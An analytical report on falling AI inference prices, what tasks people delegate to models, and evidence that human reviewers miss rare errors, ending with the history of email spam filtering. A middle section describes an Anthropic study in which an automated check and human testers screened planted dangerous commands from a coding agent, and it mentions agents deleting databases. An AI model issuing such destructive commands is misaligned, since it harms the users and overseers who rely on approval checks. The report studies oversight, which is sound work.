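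In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) study price differences between companies that host the same open-weight model. On OpenRouter, a host whose price was 1% higher served 1.11% fewer tokens. Much of this is customers, or OpenRouter's software, switching between hosts, which adds nothing to total use. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of the whole market to be much smaller in the short run. They leave open a larger response over years, since firms take time to decide what to use models for. This slower response matters more for delegation, because people have to set up a tool such as an email sorter before they can delegate to it, and they don't do that in response to a 5% drop in token prices in one week.

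*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that demand responded weakly to price overall, although some very cheap models were heavily used. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2025) noted that open-weight models had only about a quarter of the traffic, even though they cost 10 to 100 times less than proprietary ones.

The best sign in the 2025 data that cheap models lead people to delegate new work comes from two launches that Demirer and colleagues compared. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap but not especially capable model, in the same month. Total use of OpenRouter grew along with use of Flash, which may mean people were giving it work they hadn't been giving to any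 model. The evidence is weak because it covers twenty days on either side of each launch, and one big customer joining OpenRouter that week could have produced the same pattern.

### The surge of 2026

OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion by October 2026, according to Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Dubach (2026) notes in *Jevons Paradox in AI* that Google, whose customers include ordinary consumers, processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago. Between early January and late November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold, while the average price fell 84%. Taken at face value, these figures imply a price elasticity of demand of about 2.2.

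Token use became less responsive to price during the year. OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth (up to November 16), and in the latest four-week comparison tokens rose 39% while spending stayed flat, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Flat spending implies an elasticity of about 1, although Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, described the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero. At zero, token use wouldn't have grown at all. Even with flat spending, a team of reviewers would have had much more to read.

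Two days earlier, EconoTimes reported that paid token use rose 79% from October to November, while the average price fell 39% and spending rose 8%. The article doesn't name a source for these figures or identify the platforms or customers they cover. It presents them alongside rental rates for AI chips and prices for memory chips, so they may come from an analyst's monthly market summary. They imply an elasticity of 1.2, the same as OpenRouter's measure, but they could easily be based on OpenRouter's data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

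None of these 2026 elasticities shows the effect of a price cut, because the average price depends on what people buy. Suppose a firm uses 100 million tokens a month for programming at $2 per million, then sets up an email sorter that uses 900 million tokens at 10 cents per million. Its token use rises tenfold and its average price falls by 86%, to 29 cents. That gives an elasticity of 1.2, although no seller changed a price. Something like this probably happened on a large scale in November, when overfeed.news found most list prices unchanged and EconoTimes reported heavier use of two cheap models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The average price also falls when businesses move existing work to cheaper models, for example by steering staff away from the most expensive ones, but this delegates nothing new. A lower average price therefore doesn't show whether firms have delegated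 new tasks, as the firm with the email sorter did.

Price and capability also change together. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the quality-adjusted price of inference falls by about 70% a year, and that the decline comes from new models rather than price cuts on existing ones. A customer who starts delegating a task when a new model comes out may be responding to its price, its ability or both.

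The history of open-weight models suggests that price and capability both matter. These models were already very cheap in 2025, when they held about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic. By late November 2026 they held 78%, which OpenRouter attributes to the models becoming good enough for agents. Low prices seem to have had little effect until the models could do the work, and then customers switched quickly. If so, the weak elasticities of 2025 were a poor guide to what would happen once cheap models improved.

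The cleanest test of price alone is a set of discounts on OpenAI's Terra and Luna models between July 27 and August 14, 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 1.1-fold for the larger Sol model, which stayed at list price. The models were equally new, so novelty is unlikely to explain the difference. However, most of the share OpenAI gained came from other companies' models. Customers clearly respond to price when they choose a supplier, but the discounts are much weaker evidence that lower prices lead them to give AI more to do.

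OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Zhang and colleagues consider them the most price-sensitive part of the market, because most are developers who can switch models by changing one line of code, and none are large companies with negotiated contracts. Still, token use has outgrown spending elsewhere too. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) reported that tokens rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold among businesses that Ramp tracks. Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating more workflows. That is plausible, but we can't tell from totals like these what the tokens were used for.

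### Which tasks people hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index is more informative about that, because it uses AI to classify samples of real requests. It distinguishes automation, where a user hands over a task with little input beyond corrections, from augmentation, where the user works on the task with Claude, learns from Claude or asks for feedback. Appel and colleagues found that in August 2025, 77% of API requests fit automation patterns and 12% augmentation, while conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, were split about evenly. They say API output typically goes straight to end users or into other software.

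By November 2025, office and administrative tasks had grown from 10% to 13% of API requests. Anthropic (2026), in *Economic primitives*, took this to mean that businesses were automating more routine work such as managing email, processing documents and scheduling. This is the closest the index comes to showing the delegation that the hypothesis predicts. Yet API use also became more concentrated, with the ten most common tasks rising from 28% to 32% of requests. The most common task was fixing software errors.

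In February 2026, Claude.ai users brought simpler tasks than they had three months earlier. Anthropic (2026) estimates the value of a task from the average US wage of the people who do it for a living, and the average task value fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. The ten most common tasks dropped from 24% to 19% of conversations. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, with more questions about sports results, the weather and home maintenance.

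Claude.ai users have a free account or a flat subscription, so a fall in token prices reaches them only indirectly, for instance through more generous usage limits. Cheaper inference may therefore not explain their shift toward smaller tasks. Anthropic says the early adopters were technical people with valuable uses in mind, and more casual users followed. Programmers were also moving their work from the chat website to the API. API customers do pay by the token, and the average value of their tasks has risen since the index began. If falling prices were drawing mainly small tasks into Anthropic's API, that average should have fallen.

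This counts against the hypothesis less than it might seem, because Anthropic's models are a poor place to look for the smallest tasks. Someone who wants to sort email for a hundredth of a cent per message will probably use Luna or a cheap open-weight model. Even within Anthropic's range, customers use cheaper models more for low-wage work. For every additional $10 in a task's hourly wage, the share of API requests that went to Opus, then Anthropic's most expensive class of model, rose by 2.8 percentage points, about twice the increase on Claude.ai.

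Low-paid work can still have high stakes, though. Filing a court summons, for example, is clerical work. Between November and February, sales outreach (including researching potential customers and drafting cold emails) and automated trading (including monitoring markets and proposing specific investments) each at least doubled their share of API use. A bad trade can lose a lot of money, which is more serious than wasting a stranger's time with a bad cold email.

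Later data from Anthropic, collected in spring 2026, only partly support the idea that small tasks get the least human attention. In work conversations, tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third, and users sent about one and a half times as many messages. People stayed more involved in the more valuable work, which fits the hypothesis. But when Anthropic rated how much was left to Claude's judgment, apps, websites and presentations scored highest, while calculations and translations scored low. The outputs that left most to Claude also tended to use the most tokens. Cheap inference thus makes it affordable to delegate big jobs that involve many choices, as well as tiny ones.

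### Why automation fell in February 2026

The share of API requests that fit automation patterns fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026, though cheaper inference would seem likely to raise it. Part of the fall may come from how Anthropic counts these requests.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had come to account for a large share of the API sample. It splits a programming job into many small calls, which the index labels as separate tasks. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a bug and leaves it to work, and it makes thirty calls as it edits the code, runs the tests and retries after failures. On Claude.ai this would be one conversation in which the user delegated a whole task. In the API sample, any of the thirty calls can appear as a separate record, and one from the middle of the job could look like a person and Claude refining something together, because it includes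 earlier attempts and corrections. Anthropic mentions the splitting to explain why coding is spread over so many task categories but doesn't use it to explain why automation fell, so its effect on the automation share is a conjecture.

A change in the mix of customers could have the same effect without any mislabeling. Programmers who use Claude Code may really go back and forth with it more than a billing bot does with its customers. If 77 of 100 requests are automated, adding 100 coding requests, 40 of them automated, lowers the automated share to 58.5%, even though the billing bot answers as many customers as before with no more supervision. The fall is therefore weak evidence that businesses took any decisions back from machines. Anthropic has since changed its sampling and introduced new classifiers, so the spring 2026 data can't simply extend the earlier series.

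### From tokens to decisions

A million tokens can contain thousands of decisions or hardly any. In October 2026, 99% of the tokens that agents used on OpenRouter were input, much of it text they had already read. An average agent request used 86,200 tokens and might lead to one edit in one file. The email sorter uses 500 tokens per message, so it could label 172 messages with the same amount. When agents drive the growth in tokens, as they did in 2026, tokens therefore grow faster than decisions. A huge increase in decisions that use few tokens, meanwhile, could barely change the total.

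Counting requests is only slightly better than counting tokens. In November, agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but made only 21% of its requests. Their conversations averaged 112 turns in October, and many of those turns may have served a single task. An email sorter, by contrast, could label fifty emails in one request. OpenRouter also has to guess which customers are agents from signals such as how often they call tools, how long their inputs are and how quickly their requests follow each other. A sorter sends short messages and needs no tools, so OpenRouter might well classify it as a human user even if no human ever checks its labels.

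None of these records include whether anyone reviewed the output. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of requests or responses, and OpenRouter points out that a person could be closely supervising what it classifies as an agent. Anthropic can analyze the exchange with Claude but not what happens afterward. If a clerk reads every one of a refund bot's proposals in a separate program, the index would still count them as automation. It could also count a user as collaborating if they typed "keep going" ten times without reading the output.

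## Experiments and field studies of people who check machines

Experimenters can test whether people check what they approve by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers notice. They have done this with simulated cockpits, luggage scans, mammograms and, most recently, a coding agent.

### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency is when people monitor a usually reliable automated system too little to notice its failures. Automation bias is the related habit of giving a machine's advice too much weight. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as a fraudulent refund that goes through because a clerk never looks at unflagged ones. It also leads to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, such as a bot's advice to turn down a valid claim.

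*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Each person steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored for system faults and fixed most of them, and the person was supposed to catch the faults it missed. For some people, the program caught a constant share of faults, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant program were much worse at spotting its failures than people with the alternating one.

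*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier version with 24 people in more detail. In each ten-minute block, the program caught either 14 or 9 of 16 faults. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a needle had moved away from the center of its dial. People with the alternating program soon caught over 80% of these faults, while the detection rate for people with the constant program stayed low. The experimenters had warned everyone that the program was fallible and needed supervision, but they had also told people to focus on steering and fuel, which probably made the missed faults harder to notice. When they switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

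People were about as complacent with a program that caught 56% of faults as with one that caught 88%. With only about six people per subgroup, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Still, it suggests that a machine doesn't have to be nearly perfect for people to stop watching it, and that consistent behavior may be enough.

When people in the 1993 experiment had nothing to do except monitor the program, they caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Someone approving a coding agent's commands before they run is usually trying to get something else done, and so is in a worse position to catch errors than a clerk whose whole job is to check refunds.

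*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the field, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. A company therefore can't expect much from telling its reviewers to be careful.

### When errors are rare

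Even reviewers with no other work tend to miss more when there is very little to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search artificial luggage scans for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

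A reviewer can miss a target because it looks like everything else, or because the reviewer wants strong evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyze such decisions, measures these two causes separately. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people demand much more evidence, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items didn't reliably change. Radiologists and security officers showed no significant difference from novices. Small studies reported the largest effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

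The effect was also stronger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, since the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI output rarely get such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect on them. However, a developer who approves a command and sees the work continue as usual gets similar feedback.

Demanding more evidence when targets are rare is partly sensible. A reviewer who wants to keep expected losses as low as possible should reject an item when

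likelihood ratio > (share of good items ÷ share of bad items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the item were bad than if it were good. If both mistakes are equally serious, the right side equals 1 when half the items are bad and 99 when one in a hundred is bad. In the second case, it returns to 1 if a miss is 99 times as serious as a false alarm, so in theory the seriousness of a miss can offset the rarity of bad items.

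In practice they don't seem to cancel it fully. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers (30%). Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in normal work.

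The radiologists did worse when they believed a patient's life might depend on them, so low stakes don't explain the gap. Rarity may explain only part of it, because a clinic differs from a laboratory in other ways too.

They also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, on 20% of healthy cases compared with 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance. If these rates held for 10,000 ordinary women, about 30 of whom have cancer, reading their scans as the radiologists did in the laboratory would find about five more cancers than reading them as they did in the clinic, and cause about 700 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade is debatable. Caution is much easier to justify with a coding agent, since rejecting a harmless command usually takes only a few seconds.

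Serious errors by AI systems may be much rarer than 1%. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analyzed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. People playing a game have little reason to be thorough, so the trend is more informative than the exact detection rates.

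Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. One common explanation is that people give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) mainly attribute the misses to drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time.

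In either case, a more reliable model weakens the economic argument for review because there are fewer errors to catch and reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In the refund example, cutting the model's error rate from 2% to 0.2% raised the break-even loss from $30 to $300, assuming the reviewer still caught half of the errors. If the reviewer catches only a quarter because errors are now so rare, the break-even loss rises to $600. A company that measured its reviewers' detection rate on last year's model would overestimate how much their reviews of this year's model are worth.

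### When the AI gets better

In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI systems of different quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with a weaker one. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, which revisits the experiment, concludes that businesses should optimize the combined performance of people and AI, because it may not rise in step with the AI's accuracy.

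This can't continue forever as AI improves. Suppose an attentive recruiter working with an AI that is right 75% of the time makes the right choice 82% of the time. If the AI improves to 80% and the recruiter starts accepting all its recommendations, the recruiter's accuracy falls to 80%. If the AI improves to 95%, the recruiter can accept everything and still do far better than before. The danger is greatest when a system is accurate enough that people stop paying attention but still makes too many errors to go unchecked. On tasks like sorting email, current models are probably past that stage. However, high average accuracy isn't enough when the remaining errors include deleting a database.

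### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of people approving an agent's actions. Auto mode is an automated check, like Auto-review in Codex, and blocks Claude Code actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment with Claude Code, which occasionally asked them to approve a command. They knew they were being evaluated but not what behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

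The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands one caught and the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that got past auto mode. Having testers review the commands auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If human and machine misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands auto mode missed were probably harder for people to catch too. This is a problem for companies that plan to have people catch whatever a machine check misses.

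People also got worse as a session went on. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after at least 50 prompts, by which point their review was nominal. Auto mode's rejection rate stayed flat.

There are several reasons not to take these numbers at face value:

- Anthropic sells the product and published the results as its reason for making auto mode the default. Auto mode also lets agents run for longer, which is good for business.
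- The testers had nothing of their own to lose. Wiping a directory in someone else's test environment is a minor mishap, and some testers may have reasonably assumed that nothing there mattered. A developer working on a company's live database would presumably be more careful.
- Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode and the testers rejected harmless commands in the study. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms.
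- The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue or habit. Testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through them fastest, in which case they might have missed the command at the start as well.

Participants knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, both of which should have made them perform better than usual. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is also so wide that only very strong objections could account for it. The study is good evidence that routine approval prompts provide little protection, but it is a poor guide to how many dangerous commands a developer would catch when it mattered. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

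### Other evidence on language models

Much of the other recent evidence on generative AI is weaker because it comes from surveys and small studies. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review it in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confidence the workers had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. That is consistent with complacency, but it would also be sensible behavior if their confidence were justified.

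Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with a language model, with a search engine or without help. In the first session, 83% of those who used the language model couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written. They seem to have barely read work they were submitting as their own. But the study is small, and critics have published a list of problems with its analysis and reporting.

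Adding a person to an AI system doesn't reliably improve it. Margondai and colleagues point out that in experiments, human-AI teams often do worse than the better of the two alone, and that these teams fail mainly because people tend to accept AI output automatically. Most of these experiments used simple classifiers that predate current language models, and the results vary enormously.

### Loss of skill

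Complacent reviewers still know how to recognize an error and may do so once something alerts them, but reviewers who have lost that skill can't, even when they look carefully.

The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how often experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they worked without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before AI assistance became routine at their hospitals, and in 22.4% afterward.

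In this observational study, the researchers compared two periods without controlling what else changed between them. The doctors may have lost skill, but they may also have made less effort when the AI was off, or seen different patients. For example, suppose doctors always find adenomas in 70% of the patients who have them. If the share of patients with adenomas fell from 40.6% to 32%, the detection rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with no change in skill.

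The critics whom Margondai and colleagues cite note that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. The study included only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they look for growths. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, didn't decline significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomized trial had also found that this type of AI didn't improve detection. If that's right, doctors would have less reason to come to depend on it.

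A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them look for adenomas in the same recordings unaided. Until someone does that, the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is a reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that AI made them worse.

Evidence from aviation is older and covers more of the mechanism. In simulator tests, pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills fairly well but lost more of the thinking skills needed for manual flight, such as keeping track of the situation and working out what has failed. Reviewing an AI's decisions depends mostly on thinking skills like these. According to Gan and Gan, another study found that recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a manual approach.

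Some regulators therefore require practice. American airline pilots must make three takeoffs and landings in their type of aircraft every 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep their active status, and they take an operating test every year. But writing such rules is easier than making them target the right skill. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

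There is some evidence that people who use language models may fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI assistance affected how well people learned to use a programming library. The effect depended on how they used the AI, so cheap assistance doesn't inevitably leave people unable to check the AI's work.

### Remedies

Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, but only one worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That method interrupted the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their performance. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

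Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that scattering planted targets through the work is about as effective. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 real displays contained a T. Some students also saw 50 planted displays, all of which contained a T, and learned afterward where it was. These students found more of the real Ts with the planted displays than without them, and their false alarms didn't increase.

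Further experiments suggested that planting works because it makes targets seem more common, and that the feedback itself matters less. The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. A company that plants commands to delete databases may make its reviewers better at spotting deletions but not leaked passwords. Cheap models could help by generating a wide variety of realistic errors, though these would still leave out errors that nobody anticipated.

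Planting adds little work when real errors are very rare. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, planting one dangerous command for every hundred real ones lengthens the reviewer's job by 1% and makes dangerous commands about a hundred times as common. But they would make up only about 1% of the total, the level at which people in Wolfe's luggage experiment missed 30% of targets. Raising their share to 10% would make the job about 11% longer.

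Results outside the laboratory are less encouraging. Many countries already require a system that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, mainly to train and monitor airport screeners. Even so, *Individual differences* cites miss rates for baggage screeners as high as 95%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that breast screening with inserted test cases found no more cancers than having two people read each scan. Two readers cost twice as much, and studies disagree about whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect.

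Several other ideas that sound reasonable have done little. Becker and colleagues list a few of them:

- making people wait before they can answer
- showing half of the display at a time
- using an eye tracker to show people which parts they haven't looked at
- filming them, which improved detection in general but not the extra misses caused by rarity

False feedback can make people more suspicious. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training look for cancers that appeared in 4% of mammograms. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers, when most people missed 20%. That group went on to miss fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but it raised more false alarms and was no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. When the experimenters gave people false feedback about both types of error, false alarms rose and misses didn't fall. Accepting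 more false alarms to reduce misses may be reasonable when false alarms do little harm. But as a long-term policy, lying to reviewers about their performance would probably fail once they found out.

Forcing people to commit to a judgment first has had mixed results. In one search experiment, people had to pick the item that looked most like the target, even when there was no target. The low-prevalence effect vanished, but only because everyone picked something every time. The effect came back when other experimenters added a second step asking whether the item really was a target. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports better results with designs that made people think before they saw or accepted an AI's advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing people the AI's explanation. But people liked the most effective designs least,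 and managers who want fast approvals may also dislike them.

In the flight simulator, people and the program together caught more faults when the program's reliability alternated than when it stayed constant, even though the program caught the same share on average. Few companies would deliberately make a good system worse, but they could get some of the same benefit by handing work back to people at intervals. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when people took over a task again after ten minutes of automation. Giving reviewers no other work would also help, since complacency disappeared in the simulator when monitoring was the only task. Both options use up some of the staff time that the AI was bought to save.

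### Stakes, volume or rarity

The evidence is strongest for the effect of rarity, because experimenters have varied it directly in dozens of studies. In the flight simulator experiments, people were no more alert with the less reliable program. This doesn't contradict the other studies, because both programs failed at least twice every ten minutes, so neither tested what happens when failures are rare.

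Volume matters if it means other tasks compete for the reviewer's attention. It is less clear whether making many similar decisions has an effect of its own. Anthropic's testers got worse after 50 prompts, but by then they had seen 50 presumably harmless prompts and had good reason to expect another. An experiment could separate the effect of volume from the effect of expectation by planting dangerous commands at different rates in sessions of the same length.

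Higher stakes reduce misses somewhat. In Kunar and colleagues' last experiment, people missed fewer cancers after the experimenters stressed the medical importance of the task. Financial rewards for finding rare targets have also reduced misses. Some evidence suggests that professionals reading real mammograms don't lose attention over time as people do in the laboratory. This is a reason to doubt that a careful developer's detection rate would fall from 17% to 5% in one session. But the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had good reason to be careful and still missed 30% of the cancers.

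A price cut can make serious errors rarer in a reviewer's queue, even though the model is no more accurate, if the company adds minor decisions to that queue. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 important decisions a month, of which 20 contain serious errors. If the company adds 99,000 minor decisions, serious errors fall from 2% of the queue to 0.02%. The reviewer would probably miss more of the 20, even with enough time to read everything. The minor decisions will also contain minor errors, which makes the problem worse. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people who search for several kinds of target at once get better at finding the common ones and worse at finding the rare ones. Keeping important decisions in a separate queue avoids this, as long as the person or system sorting them can tell which ones are important.

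## How checking lapsed in email spam filtering

In the mid-1990s, email users decided for themselves which messages were junk, usually by glancing at the subject line and pressing delete. Software now makes nearly all of these decisions, and usually nobody looks at the result. This history shows how people stop checking a minor decision once a machine can make it for almost nothing, and how they find out about the machine's mistakes afterward. It can't show the effect of a falling price, because running a spam filter was cheap from the start.

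### Two errors of unequal cost

Early filters followed handwritten rules, such as blocking messages that contained "be over 21". In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues trained a filter on mail that a user had already sorted. It estimated the probability that a new message was junk from its words, from stock phrases such as "FREE!", and from clues such as whether it arrived at night. The filter classified a message as junk only if that probability exceeded 99.9%, because losing a legitimate message is usually much worse than seeing a junk one.

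The researchers tried the filter on one user's mail for a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and misclassified 3 of 177 legitimate ones. They then examined those three. One was a junk message forwarded with the words "Check out this spam", and the others were news stories that the user didn't much care about. The researchers concluded that the user would have lost nothing significant, and that such a filter was practical for commercial use. They could judge the loss only because a person had looked at the three messages, a step that a commercial filter would make unnecessary.

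### The λ threshold

In 2000, a group of Greek researchers worked out when such a filter is worth using. They let λ be the number of missed spam messages that do as much harm as one wrongly blocked legitimate message. If a message has probability p of being spam, letting it through has an expected cost of p, and blocking it has an expected cost of λ(1 − p). Blocking is therefore better when

p > λ ÷ (1 + λ).

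The right λ depends on what happens to blocked mail. The table lists the values that Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues chose in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, and shows who could catch a mistake at each one.

| Blocked message | λ | Block if spam probability exceeds | Who can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the mailbox with a flag | 1 | 50% | Recipient |
| Goes back to the sender, who can resend it | 9 | 90% | Sender |
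| Deleted unseen | 999 | 99.9% | Nobody |

In the second scheme, the sender would get an apology, a private address to write to, and a riddle such as "Include in the subject the capital of France" to keep out spammers' software. λ is set to 9 to account for the sender's extra work. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues noted in a companion paper, *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, that λ could be as low as 1 if the recipient doesn't care about that work.

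Researchers tested filters on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list mixed with 481 spam messages, and compared the total harm with and without a filter. Sahami's type of filter reduced the harm by a factor of 5.4 if it only flagged spam, and by a factor of 3.8 if it returned spam to the sender. When it deleted spam, it beat having no filter at only one of the 14 settings they tried, because deleting one legitimate message counted as much as missing 999 spam messages, and there were only 481 to catch.

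Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues got worse results on one researcher's own mail in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000). They left out most messages from regular correspondents, since an address book could let those through. With λ at 999, every filter they tested did more harm than good. The best one caught 47% of the spam, but its scores imply that it also deleted about three of 618 legitimate messages, which made it nearly seven times worse than no filter.

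They concluded that filters needed additional safety nets, such as returning blocked mail to the sender. A 99.9% threshold leaves almost no room for overconfidence, and Sahami's type of filter is prone to it because it treats every word as independent evidence. If "free" and "money" tend to appear together, it counts them as two separate clues. Sahami and colleagues knew that its probabilities weren't very accurate but still found the 99.9% threshold reasonable. (Androutsopoulos and colleagues were more hopeful about a filter that compares each message with similar old ones, though they thought it would need careful configuration.)

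A single value of λ is also crude. With λ at 999, the three misclassified messages in Sahami's test week would make the filter 67 times worse than no filter, yet the user lost nothing of value. In another week, one of the three might have been a court summons. The filter estimates how likely a message is to be spam but doesn't estimate how much a mistake would matter.

### From flags to folders to rejection

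Email providers mostly settled on a spam folder, a compromise between flagging spam and deleting it. The folder's safety depends on whether people check it. Suppose a misfiled message does as much harm as one missed spam if its recipient finds it in time, and 999 times as much if not. If people find nine in ten of their misfiled messages, the average harm λ is about 101 times that of a missed spam, and the filter should block only messages that are at least 99.0% likely to be spam. If they find half, λ is 500 and the threshold should be 99.8%. A provider should therefore make its filter more cautious as its users stop checking the folder.

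There is little evidence on how often people check their junk folders. An Associated Press story on News On 6, *E-mail reliability at risk as spam controls get aggressive* (2005), described junk folders "that recipients never check". Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* that users open them "very infrequently". Neither source gave a figure. Even people who do look are more likely to miss wanted messages because these are rare among the junk, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect.

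By 2005, many providers were also rejecting mail at the server, so it never reached any folder. They often used shared lists to block mail by the address of the sending computer. Kottelin (2005) pointed out in *Verizon blocking all IP addresses delegated by RIPE?* that broader lists block more legitimate mail. Recipients couldn't recover rejected messages even by turning their own spam filters off.

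In one way, rejection can be safer than a spam folder. If the server returns an error message, the sender knows to try something else, much as in the scheme with a λ of 9. The person Kottelin was replying to knew from the returned messages that Verizon, a large American internet provider, was blocking all of a school's email. But News On 6 reported that senders didn't always get an error message.

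Providers moved in this direction largely because of volume. A 1997 study cited by Androutsopoulos and colleagues found that spam made up about 10% of a corporate network's incoming mail. By 2005, Verizon put the share at 80% to 90% and said its system couldn't handle the load without blocking. At those rates, someone who received 20 wanted messages a day would have had to delete about two spam messages a day in 1997 and 80 to 180 in 2005. That was too much for people to review by hand, so automated checks replaced their review.

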